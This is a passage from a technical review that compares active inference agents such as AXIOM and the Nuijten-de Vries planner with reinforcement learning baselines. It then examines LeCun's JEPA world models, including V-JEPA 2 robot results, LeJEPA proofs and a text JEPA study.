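*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) answers this more precisely by proving that, while the agent's model stays fixed, minimising expected free energy is a convex Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical setting for RL, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. In ordinary RL, the total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. A convex Markov decision process allows the objective to be a curved function of those frequencies, as long as it curves in only one direction. In expected free energy, the preferences and the ambiguity behave like an ordinary reward. The only curved term rewards the agent for spreading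 its visits over many states, which RL researchers already study as maximum-entropy exploration.

Supporters reply that active inference explains why one quantity should govern both perception and planning. Variational free energy alone doesn't produce the information term, so Nuijten and colleagues add factors called epistemic priors to the agent's model. These factors favour plans that keep many future states open, lead to clear observations, or help the agent learn about its parameters. Minimising the free energy of the enlarged model then gives the expected free energy plus a penalty for departing from the model's predictions. But they choose the priors to get this result, and the priors depend on beliefs the agent is still calculating. The derivation therefore shows that curiosity is compatible with minimising free energy, but not that it follows from it.

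Active inference differs from ordinary RL because no fixed reward function can express its objective. But it is closely related to model-based RL with an exploration bonus, and Milosevic and colleagues note that large active inference agents already use much the same parts as recent RL systems, including a learned world model and a network that chooses actions. If active inference worked well, the big laboratories could probably adopt its objective while keeping their neural networks and computers. A version that also replaced gradient descent with Bayesian updating throughout would be harder for them to adopt.

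### The free energy principle and falsifiability

Friston's broader claim, the free energy principle, is about anything that persists over time, including cells and brains. De Vries lists three assumptions behind it. First, the system and its environment change according to fixed tendencies plus random noise. Second, the probability of finding them in each state stays constant over the period of interest, as when a body keeps its temperature within a narrow range. Third, the system has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, made up of its sensory and active states. Once we know the state of the boundary, also knowing the state of the inside doesn't help us infer the state of the outside.

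Under these assumptions, the internal and active states tend to move towards more probable conditions, which is the same as reducing surprisal. We can then treat the internal states as encoding beliefs about the outside world and describe their motion as minimising free energy. De Vries concedes that this interpretation is "not forced by the dynamics themselves".

The best-known complaint about the free energy principle is that no experiment could falsify it. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes objects to a grand theory of the whole brain that is supposed to cover even the brainstem circuit that controls heart rate. He has no objection to the narrower hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus process sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference, because that might be true or false. If the principle holds for every living thing by definition, we can't use it to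 work out which of them learn a model of the world.

Its defenders largely accept the premise. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but lets a physicist calculate the path of a particular ball. Similarly, they say, a researcher who commits to a specific generative model for some organism has a theory that experiments can refute. Beren Millidge makes a similar comparison in *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), arguing that for any law of motion one could presumably find some quantity that it minimises, and that the principle of least action is useful anyway. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* also treats the free energy principle as a mathematical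 structure for developing theories.

The comparison with physics is less secure than its frequent use suggests. *Forced Friends* (Radomski and Dołęga, 2024) found that some papers call the free energy principle merely similar to the physical one, while others call the two equivalent. Gershman raises a more practical problem, which is that a test of a specific model also tests its additional assumptions, so a failed test doesn't show which part was wrong. For example, predictive coding, in which the brain passes prediction errors up a hierarchy, follows from the principle only if we also assume a hierarchical model, beliefs with a particular shape, an approximation to the free energy and a particular way of minimising it, though it is often presented as following from the principle alone.

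The reply succeeds as a defence of the mathematics, but it also means that the principle isn't evidence that active inference will produce capable machines. If the principle describes every system that persists, it describes a bacterium as well as a person, so it gives no reason to expect one engineering method to outperform another. De Vries himself says that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated".

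### Why planning is costly

RL agents often plan by dynamic programming. The agent works backwards from the last step, calculating and storing the best total reward it can get from each state. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, planning ten steps ahead takes about 4,000 small calculations if each move has one outcome. Listing every sequence of ten moves would give more than a million plans for each starting square.

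Dynamic programming works because the reward in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Information gain does depend on the agent's history, because the first pull of lever B yields 0.673 nats and the second yields none. The score depends on what the agent believes, so a single number per state isn't enough. The agent could treat its beliefs as part of the state, but it would then have infinitely many states, since its confidence in lever B could be any number between 0 and 1.

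The agent also needs to plan how it will react to what it learns. With c = 10 and two pulls left, the best fixed sequence is lever A twice, which scores 10 (lower is better), while lever B followed by lever A scores 10.327. But an agent that starts with lever B can pull it again if it paid and switch to lever A if it didn't, which scores 8.327. To find this strategy, the agent must consider every possible observation as well as every action. With four actions and two possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan has about a billion branches.

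Early active inference agents searched through lists or trees of this kind, which limited them to small problems. Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the computation. Milosevic and colleagues replace the curved part of the objective with a temporary reward that is higher for states the current policy rarely reaches. They solve this problem by a form of dynamic programming, recalculate the reward for the new policy, and repeat. With a fixed model, the best policy found so far approaches the optimum, and its error shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. When the agent also updates its model from the data it collects, they prove only that there is at least one policy that another round of updates would leave unchanged, provided that small changes in the policy change the model only slightly. They leave open whether the agent will reach such a policy and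 whether it would be stable.

Another approach, called message passing, divides the model into small connected parts that exchange summaries of their local probabilities. In an example by de Vries with seven variables that can each take ten values, this reduces a calculation from about a million operations to a few hundred. Nuijten and colleagues extend the method to planning with all the entropy terms of active inference.

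Nuijten and de Vries instead improve a plan by gradient descent through a neural network that predicts what each action will do. This avoids searching a tree, but it counts the information from a region again at every step the plan spends there. In the lever example, the same error would credit two pulls of lever B with 1.346 nats when they can supply only 0.673. Their agent also can't account for a goal beyond its planning horizon, so only curiosity guides it until it gets closer. Planning further ahead takes more computation at every step, so even an agent that learned from very little data could still benefit from more computing power.

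## Active inference: what its agents have achieved

Active inference agents have learned simple video games and small control problems from a few thousand steps of experience, sometimes much faster than good reinforcement learning agents. Earlier agents usually handled one task each, using a model that researchers had designed for that task. In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) tried to build a single agent, also called AXIOM, that could learn many games. The three named researchers worked at VERSES, a company in Vancouver where Friston was chief science officer.

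### How AXIOM learns and plans

AXIOM learns from the images on the screen. Its world model consists of four mixture models, which sort data into clusters and describe each cluster with a probability distribution.

| Model | What it does | Maximum size |
|---|---|---|
| Slot model | Groups pixels into objects by their colour and position | 32 objects |
| Identity model | Groups objects into types by their colour and shape | 32 types |
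| Transition model | Keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share | 500 motions |
| Recurrent model | Predicts an object's next motion and the next reward from its position, its type, the nearest other object and the player's action | 5,000 clusters |

In a game where the player hits a ball with a paddle, the slot model finds the ball and the paddle, and the identity model classifies them as different types. The transition model has one motion for a falling ball and another for a rising one. When the ball gets close to the paddle, the recurrent model predicts that it will switch from falling to rising.

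All four models start small and grow. AXIOM adds a cluster when none of its existing ones explains a new piece of data well enough. Its updates use direct formulas that amount to revising counts and averages, so it doesn't need gradient descent or a store of old images to retrain on.

Every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries merging pairs of clusters in the recurrent model. It keeps a merger if the predictions of rewards and motions get no worse. Suppose the player has lost a point each time the ball hit the bottom of the screen, and the model has a separate cluster for each of the three places where this happened. Merging the three clusters produces a rule that also covers the places in between.

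To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions each and takes the first action of the best one. It scores each sequence by the predicted reward plus 0.1 times the information gain about the recurrent model. Heins and colleagues set that weight by hand, so AXIOM has the same kind of adjustable exploration bonus as many RL agents.

### Ten games made for the test

Heins and colleagues used a language model to help make Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that resemble classics such as Pong and Breakout. The games use single-coloured shapes and offer two to five possible actions. The player gains a point for each success and loses one for each failure. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game.

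AXIOM was compared with two RL agents known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without building a world model. DreamerV3 learns a world model with neural networks and uses it to practise in simulation. The table shows the total reward over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns show results for versions of AXIOM with one part removed.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
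|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce (Pong) | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode (catch falling bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
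| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact (Breakout) | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |
| Mean of the ten games | 71 | 2 | 2 | 37 | 85 |

AXIOM won by a very large margin on Gold and Hunt, and clearly on Explode and Fruits. On Aviate, Impact and Jump, at least one rival did about as well. AXIOM came last on Cross and Drive, by gaps too large to put down to chance. Heins and colleagues write that its average reward was higher than or on par with both rivals' in every game, but this is inconsistent with their own scores for Cross and Drive.

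Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 in *Verses' AXIOM*, a report for the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics, and got nearly the same scores. DreamerV3 again won on Cross and Drive. It also scored higher on Impact, by 204 to 188, though that difference is well within the variation between runs. The three call their report an independent validation, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES. The scores seem reproducible, but the repeat used the same ten games, so we still don't know how AXIOM would do on games VERSES didn't design.

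With more training, the two RL agents made some progress on Gold and Hunt. After 100,000 steps on Hunt, BBF reached about the level AXIOM had reached after 10,000, while DreamerV3 had hardly improved. Both agents learned Gold but levelled off below AXIOM's score.

AXIOM's model is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model takes 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM needs another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step for planning, which BBF doesn't do. AXIOM therefore takes at least twice as long per step as BBF, although it learns more from each step.

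### Where AXIOM's advantage comes from

Curiosity did not produce AXIOM's high scores. Without the information gain, the mean score was higher in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that collisions usually lose the agent a point in these games but are very informative early on, so a curious agent has more of them.

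Without the information gain, AXIOM got the best score in the Cross row, −7, but it had stopped trying to cross the road after its first few collisions. In harder games, an agent that stopped trying so early would never find the reward.

Merging clusters mattered much more. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. The player can move freely in both games, so an agent learns slowly if it has to learn separately what happens at each place on the screen.

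When AXIOM keeps its model and planner but maximises only reward, it is an ordinary model-based RL agent, and it does at least as well on these games as the full version. Its advantage over BBF and DreamerV3 must therefore come mainly from the model. The explanation could be the model's Bayesian updating, which is a central part of active inference, or its built-in assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and affect their neighbours, which BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn from pixels.

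The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because neither rival had objects built in. A better test would compare AXIOM with a neural network that also represents the screen as a list of objects. Heins and colleagues mention several RL systems of this kind but didn't test AXIOM against any of them.

Some evidence suggests that built-in knowledge is important. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be to affect each other. When Heins and colleagues set this distance by hand for each game, the mean score over the ten games rose from 71 to about 94. The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions very well, since they consist of plain shapes that move smoothly and only occasionally interact.

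Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions, and they hope to have the agent learn them before it moves on to Atari games or Minecraft. Until then, AXIOM resembles the systems Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*, which got an early lead from built-in knowledge and later lost to more general methods. AXIOM could avoid that outcome if its assumptions are as widely useful as convolution has been in computer vision.

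One practical benefit of the explicit model is that researchers can adjust it directly. When Heins and colleagues changed all the colours halfway through training, AXIOM often treated the recoloured objects as new ones, and its score dropped until it had relearned how they behave. Because its variables have readable meanings, the researchers could set it to identify objects by shape alone, which prevented the drop in games where shape is enough to tell objects apart. Doing the same in a large neural network would be much harder.

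### Problems with rare rewards

Nuijten and de Vries, by contrast, found that curiosity was essential for an agent that had to search for its reward. They used four classic control problems: swinging a pendulum upright, rocking a weak car up a hill, swinging the tip of a two-part arm (the acrobot) above a line, and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so the agent can't use it to tell which way to go until it gets close.

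Their agent has no built-in knowledge of objects. It learns a world model with neural networks. Only the last layer of each network is Bayesian, which makes the information gain easy to calculate. The agent plans 40 steps ahead and has no learned policy. Each problem had ten runs, and each run lasted ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps.

Nuijten and de Vries compared it with three RL methods. PETS plans with a group of five neural networks. MBPO trains a policy partly on simulated experience, and SAC trains one on real experience only. Nuijten and de Vries also gave PETS an exploration bonus, using the weight that worked best on each problem. The table shows the share of steps each agent spent at the goal in its tenth episode.

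| Problem | Active inference | Same agent without information gain | PETS | PETS with bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 21% | 0% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 30% | 8% | 5% |

Without the information gain, the agent did worse than random actions on three of the four problems. When none of its simulated plans reached the goal, it rated them all equally, so it stayed near its starting point. On the acrobot, it had visited only 0.2% of the possible states by the tenth episode, compared with 17% for the full agent. Cart-pole was the exception because random movements often swing the pole upright, so the agent reached the goal by chance.

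The mountain car figures mean little, because a car that gets over the top of the hill usually stays there and even random actions score 32%. Nuijten and de Vries had planned to count successful runs but changed the measure after seeing the results. By the original measure, their agent's lead over PETS with a bonus is significant on the mountain car but not on the acrobot. Removing the information gain has an equally clear effect on both measures.

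These results are compatible with AXIOM's. In Gameworld, a player that moves around soon wins or loses points, so it doesn't need much curiosity to find out what matters. On the pendulum and cart-pole, Nuijten and de Vries also tried a reward that rises steadily as the agent nears the goal. With that reward, the agent without information gain succeeded in every run. Curiosity seems to help when rewards are rare, and to make little difference or even do harm when they are frequent.

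The comparison with RL is less clear. An ordinary exploration bonus raised PETS from 0% to 27% on the pendulum, so RL agents can get some of the same benefit. On cart-pole, where curiosity made no difference, the new agent still scored more than twice as much as PETS. Its model and planner must therefore be better suited to these problems, which may also explain part of its lead on the pendulum. The new agent's practical advantage is that one setting worked on all four problems, while the best bonus for PETS ranged from 0 to 10.

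Nuijten and de Vries call their results a proof of concept. Their agent observes only two to six numbers at a time. It failed in all six runs on a version of cart-pole with walls close to the cart, because its smooth model couldn't represent a collision. Every other method also failed in every run.

It also retrains its networks by gradient descent on all its past data every 100 steps, and its model doesn't change in between. Supporters of active inference often promise continual learning without gradient descent. AXIOM does learn from every frame without it, but only with a structure that people designed. Nuijten and de Vries let the agent learn the structure, but had to bring back neural networks and periodic retraining. An agent that learned its own structure and also learned from every frame without gradient descent would be a much stronger rival to the present approach.

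### Factories, robots and larger models

*Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) combines active inference with deep learning for practical control. Its agent switches machines on and off to save energy in a simulated part of a car factory. The effects of a decision may appear only after hundreds of steps, so the agent's model predicts the situation 300 steps ahead in one go. A policy network is then trained to minimise expected free energy.

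The agent saved 12.5% of the energy and lost 2.6% of production. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues compare this with published results for DQN, an older RL method, under seven reward settings. None of the seven saved as much energy, but five lost less production, at 0.4% to 1.3%. The other two lost more production, so the agent clearly beat only those two. The result is respectable, but DQN is a fairly weak baseline.

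Friston and colleagues introduced renormalising generative models in 2024. Each level of these models summarises larger patches of an image and longer stretches of time than the level below. They are meant to connect raw pixels with long-term plans in a single model. AXIOM uses their idea of growing a model as data arrive, but describes objects with continuous quantities such as position, whereas the earlier models used only discrete states.

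In an undated research summary, VERSES presents these models as a step towards agents that can work in the real world. The company also describes a robot that rearranges objects over a long series of actions, and a method for building a 3D map that includes the robot's uncertainty. The summary includes no success rates or comparisons, so it is better evidence of what VERSES attempted than of how well the systems worked.

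### More compute and harder tasks

The experiments provide little evidence about how these agents would benefit from more compute. Heins and colleagues varied the number of plans that AXIOM simulates from 64 to 512 and found no significant difference in its scores, with three runs per setting. Nuijten and de Vries halved the number of steps their agent takes to improve each plan, and it still solved the pendulum and the mountain car in all three runs. More experience helped somewhat. In runs of 100 episodes, the share of time spent at the goal rose from 73% in the tenth episode to 82% in the last ten on the pendulum, and from 21% to 28% on the acrobot.

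We would expect small returns on small problems, which an agent may nearly solve with very little computation. Establishing a scaling law requires tests over a wide range of model sizes and amounts of data, on tasks hard enough for the extra resources to matter. None of these experiments comes close to that. AXIOM's fixed limits on the number of objects and motions would also have to rise before it could model anything much more complicated than an arcade game.

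*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (Hashash, Thomas and colleagues, including Friston, 2026) uses "scaling law" in a different sense, to mean a rule for deciding when an agent should stop acting out of habit and start planning. The agent follows a policy learned by RL until its surprise passes a threshold, and then chooses actions by expected free energy.

The rule was tested in a driving simulation with 64 possible states. During training, pedestrians crossed only when the cars had a red light. In the test, a pedestrian crossed while the cars had a green light. The agent with the new rule stopped and waited in every trial, while an ordinary RL agent succeeded in 3% of trials and a Bayesian one in 5%. The new agent also planned in only 63% as many steps as the Bayesian one. The result supports saving deliberate planning for unfamiliar situations, which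 could be useful in robots, but it doesn't show how performance would grow with compute.

All of these agents work towards fixed goals in narrow tasks. None of the tests involves language, programming or open-ended research, the abilities most AI forecasts are about. VERSES has claimed that Gameworld is directly relevant to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, but this doesn't show how well an active inference agent would score on it. Researchers can't yet usefully calculate effective compute for active inference, because there is no shared task on which to measure how much ordinary training would match it.

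### VERSES closes its research

VERSES launched its commercial product, a decision-making platform called Genius, in April 2025, and AXIOM followed in May. On 18 June 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for other business. The board cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of product development, and the time it would take to reach the market and earn revenue. David Scott said that the company was already desperately short of cash when he became interim chief executive in February, and that a four-month search for investors, a merger or a buyer for its assets had failed.

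The company accepted Friston's resignation in the same announcement and gave no reason for it. Its president and its chief technology officer also resigned, after disagreements with the board over issues including unpaid wages.

This is weak evidence about the science. The board did not cite a failed experiment, and a young company can run out of money even if its ideas are right. AXIOM was only 13 months old, which is very little time to turn a system that plays simple games into a product. But the failure to find a buyer suggests that the companies VERSES approached saw no large commercial advantage in the technology as it stood. That fits the experiments, in which the agents learn quickly but only on small problems.

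The work continues, mostly at universities. Nuijten and de Vries are at Eindhoven University of Technology and at Lazy Dynamics, a Dutch company. Friston is at University College London, and the driving study also involved researchers in the United States, Abu Dhabi and Australia. Researchers in Milan and at Rutgers did the factory study. AXIOM's code is public, so any of these groups could build on it. They can improve the algorithms on small problems, but a large AI laboratory would probably have to take an interest before anyone could find out what active inference can do with thousands of times more compute.

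## World models that predict in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks machines should learn mainly by predicting what happens in the world, ignoring details nobody could predict. His approach has much more funding than active inference, and researchers have tried it on real robots.

### LeCun's argument

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun explains that uncertainty is manageable in text because a language model only has to assign probabilities to a finite list of tokens. Nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to every possible next frame of a video, and those frames differ mostly in details that the earlier frames don't determine, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A model that predicts pixels wastes capacity on these details. LeCun wants the model to learn a representation that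 leaves them out, and to predict within that representation. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

LeCun has two further complaints about language models. First, companies pay experts to write answers for the models to learn from, but no set of answers can cover everything users might ask. Second, a "pure" language model doesn't search for a plan by predicting what its actions would do. He accepts that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best one do search, so the second complaint applies less to today's reasoning models than to the chatbots of 2023. Even so, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes him as calling the idea of scaling language models up to human-level intelligence "simply false".

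### How a JEPA learns

LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) in 2022. Meta, where he worked until late 2025, built the best-known version for video, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*. It learns as follows:

1. The training program cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. An encoder, E, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, which are their representation.
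3. A second encoder, E′, does the same for the complete clip.
4. A predictor, P, receives E's output and the positions of the hidden patches, and guesses what E′ produced for them.
5. The loss is the total difference between the guesses and the output of E′. Gradient descent adjusts E and P to reduce it.

The loss is |P(E(x), m) − E′(y)|, where x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the complete clip and m marks the hidden positions. The loss doesn't compare pixels, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the leaves.

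This freedom creates a problem called collapse. If both encoders gave the same list of numbers for every video, the predictor could reach zero loss by always outputting that list, but the model would have learned nothing. Language models don't have this problem because the text determines the next token.

In lecture slides, LeCun (2026) divides the remedies into two families. V-JEPA 2 uses one of them, distillation. E′ is a running average of recent versions of E, and gradient descent never adjusts it directly. Because E′ changes slowly, it gives E a fairly steady target. This works in practice, although a constant output would still have zero loss.

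The other family adds a term to the loss that encourages informative representations. In LeJEPA, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero introduced in 2025, this term pushes the representations of many different inputs toward an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A constant output puts every representation at a single point, so the term penalizes it heavily. With this term, LeJEPA doesn't need a predictor. It trains one encoder to produce similar representations of two related inputs, such as two frames of the same video.

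### Planning towards a picture

The video model can fill in missing patches, but it can't predict the effects of a robot's actions. So Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm. The predictor takes the current representation, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the next representation.

To give the robot a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder converts it to a representation, z_goal, and the planner looks for the actions a that minimise

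|P(a, s, z_now) − z_goal|

where s is the position of the arm and z_now represents what the camera currently sees. The planner samples several hundred possible actions at random, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples again from the region around them. After ten rounds the robot makes the first movement of the best plan, takes another look and starts again. Unlike expected free energy, this score gives no credit for actions that would teach the agent something.

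### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

The encoder learned from 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video. The new predictor learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no rewards and no labels marking successful attempts. Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations and had learned from over a million robot recordings. They trained Octo further on the full collection from which the predictor's recordings came. Each figure in the table is the success rate over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

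| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The box results are odd because the robot succeeded far more often at placing the box than at the grasping task, even though it has to grasp a box before placing it. The success rates are rough because there were so few trials, but the lead over Octo on the cup tasks is still too large to be luck.

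In one laboratory, Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts by generating video. It reached positions in 80% of trials and, like V-JEPA 2, grasped the box in 20%, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting every detail is wasteful, at least when a planner has to make thousands of predictions.

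The robots did very little planning of their own, however. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems looked only one action ahead. For pick-and-place tasks, a person broke the task into steps by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They say that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. LeCun proposes to solve this with a hierarchy of models, in which higher levels ignore more detail and predict further ahead, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't have one.

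*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, attaching the same kind of small predictor to several frozen video encoders and using each to plan for a simulated robot arm. The planner nearly always succeeded with V-JEPA encoders. It failed in most episodes with encoders trained to reconstruct pixels and with contrastive encoders, which learn to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. Contrastive encoders don't predict pixels either, so avoiding pixel prediction can't fully explain V-JEPA's success. The encoders also came from different projects with different training data.

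### A proof and several failures in 2026

In late May, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the variables that govern a scene, up to a rotation that doesn't affect planning. A JEPA could otherwise make accurate predictions in a representation that mixes variables a planner needs to keep apart, such as an object's position and its colour.

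The proof depends on how well features persist from one moment to the next. Suppose each true variable, such as the angle of a robot's joint, has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a moment later. If the variables follow a bell curve, a feature that is a straight-line function of one of them also has a correlation of 0.9. A purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one 0.9³, or 0.73. LeJEPA's training favors the features that persist best, so any distortion of the true variables worsens its score.

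Klindt and colleagues also proved that the bell curve is the only distribution that gives this guarantee among worlds whose variables are independent and change by a regular amount plus random noise. They tested this on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the learned representation. When the images came from an arm trained to reach targets, the angles never explained more than 50%. An agent doing useful work produces data of the second kind, so the theorem will seldom apply to robots. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data through near-random exploration.

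Tech Times reports that a benchmark posted within days of the proof found current world models brittle. This was apparently the platform that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present in *stable-worldmodel*, which can change the colours, shapes, lighting, masses and friction in a simulated task after a model has learned it. They warn that most tests closely resemble the training data, so a model can pass them without understanding how its environment works.

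*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a JEPA with only 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels and plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders. It succeeds in 98% of trials on PushT, a simple task in which an agent pushes a single object to a target. But according to *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), the same design succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM, a more varied benchmark. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports that visual changes irrelevant to the task can also ruin a JEPA's plans.

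The SLIM result exposes a weakness in LeCun's argument. A JEPA keeps what it can predict, which may not be what the task requires. If nearly everything in the picture stays still, a model can predict the next representation well while almost ignoring the small object it is supposed to move. A change to the training supports this explanation. An extra network had to infer the agent's action from two successive representations, so the encoder had to preserve whatever the action changed. Success on SLIM rose to about 35%, a large improvement, but it depended on people adding a training task that determined what the encoder kept.

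### The text study of October 2026

On 29 October, LeCun and Balestriero published a study of JEPAs that learn from text. Cadot (2026) reported it in the French outlet Numerama, in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. The headline suggests that LeCun may have proof that size doesn't determine a language model's quality, but the study measured something much narrower.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) started from the observation that vision models and language models organise the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. They trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images, three per image. The encoder learned to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image. These descriptions usually word the same scene differently,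 so the encoder learns to ignore the wording.

The main test used 1,024 captioned images. DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, represented the images, and each text model represented the captions. For every image, Balestriero and LeCun found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2 and the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption according to the text model. They then counted how many of those ten images had their captions among the ten captions.

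| Text model | Average overlap out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Text JEPA, pairing different descriptions of an image | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B, another large language model | 1.51 |
| Text encoder of CLIP, trained on 400 million image–text pairs | 1.24 |
| Next-token prediction, same size and texts as the JEPA | 1.11 |
| Text JEPA, pairing two altered copies of one description | 0.88 |
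| Chance | 0.10 |

The fairest comparison is with next-token prediction on the same texts, and the JEPA did clearly better. It matched the next-token model's score with 1/42 as many training samples. But the last JEPA in the table did worse than next-token prediction, so the advantage came from the choice of pairs. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has the mathematical form of a JEPA that pairs a piece of text with its continuation.

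The comparison with large language models is less secure. An image-captioning model wrote two of the three descriptions of each image, so the text JEPA benefited indirectly from a system that had seen the pictures. In a smaller experiment, replacing those captions with paraphrases by a model that saw only text reduced the overlap from 1.07 to 0.60. The 1.84 is also an average of three training runs that excludes a fourth, with a different setting, which scored 1.21. The average of all four would still beat Qwen2.5-72B.

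Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can reason, write or program. The text JEPA turns a sentence into a list of numbers and can't answer a question. Balestriero and LeCun had to attach a separate text generator to produce captions, and they got their best score on one standard captioning test when that generator was a small Qwen2.5 language model. A language model also has to represent grammar, tone, arithmetic and arguments, none of which DINOv2 can extract from a photograph. Representing them may lower the model's overlap with DINOv2 while making it more capable.

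### Models that generate the world

Other companies build world models that do produce pictures. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates an environment from a written description and redraws it many times a second as the user moves. Dreamer 4, also from Google DeepMind, learned to simulate the game Minecraft from recorded play. An agent trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulation learned to obtain diamonds, a long task, without playing the real game during training. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, has a platform called Marble. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, lists demonstrations of Marble in explorable games, film effects and robotics.

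LeCun claimed in his April slides that generative models based on tokens "simply do not work" on noisy, continuous data such as video. Genie 3 and Dreamer 4 make that hard to accept as a general statement. His argument about the computation these models need is stronger, since Cosmos took four minutes per action. The two approaches are also more similar than they sound, because Dreamer 4 compresses each frame and predicts the compressed version. Unlike a JEPA's, its compressed version must contain enough information to redraw the frame. Generating the pictures is also useful in practice, because people can look at them and spot mistakes, and games and films need them.

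### World models inside language models

A common objection to LeCun is that a language model must already contain a world model, because it couldn't predict text so well without one. The best-known evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. They could work out from the network's internal activity which pieces were on which squares. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new position. The network had therefore built a model of the board and was using it to predict moves.

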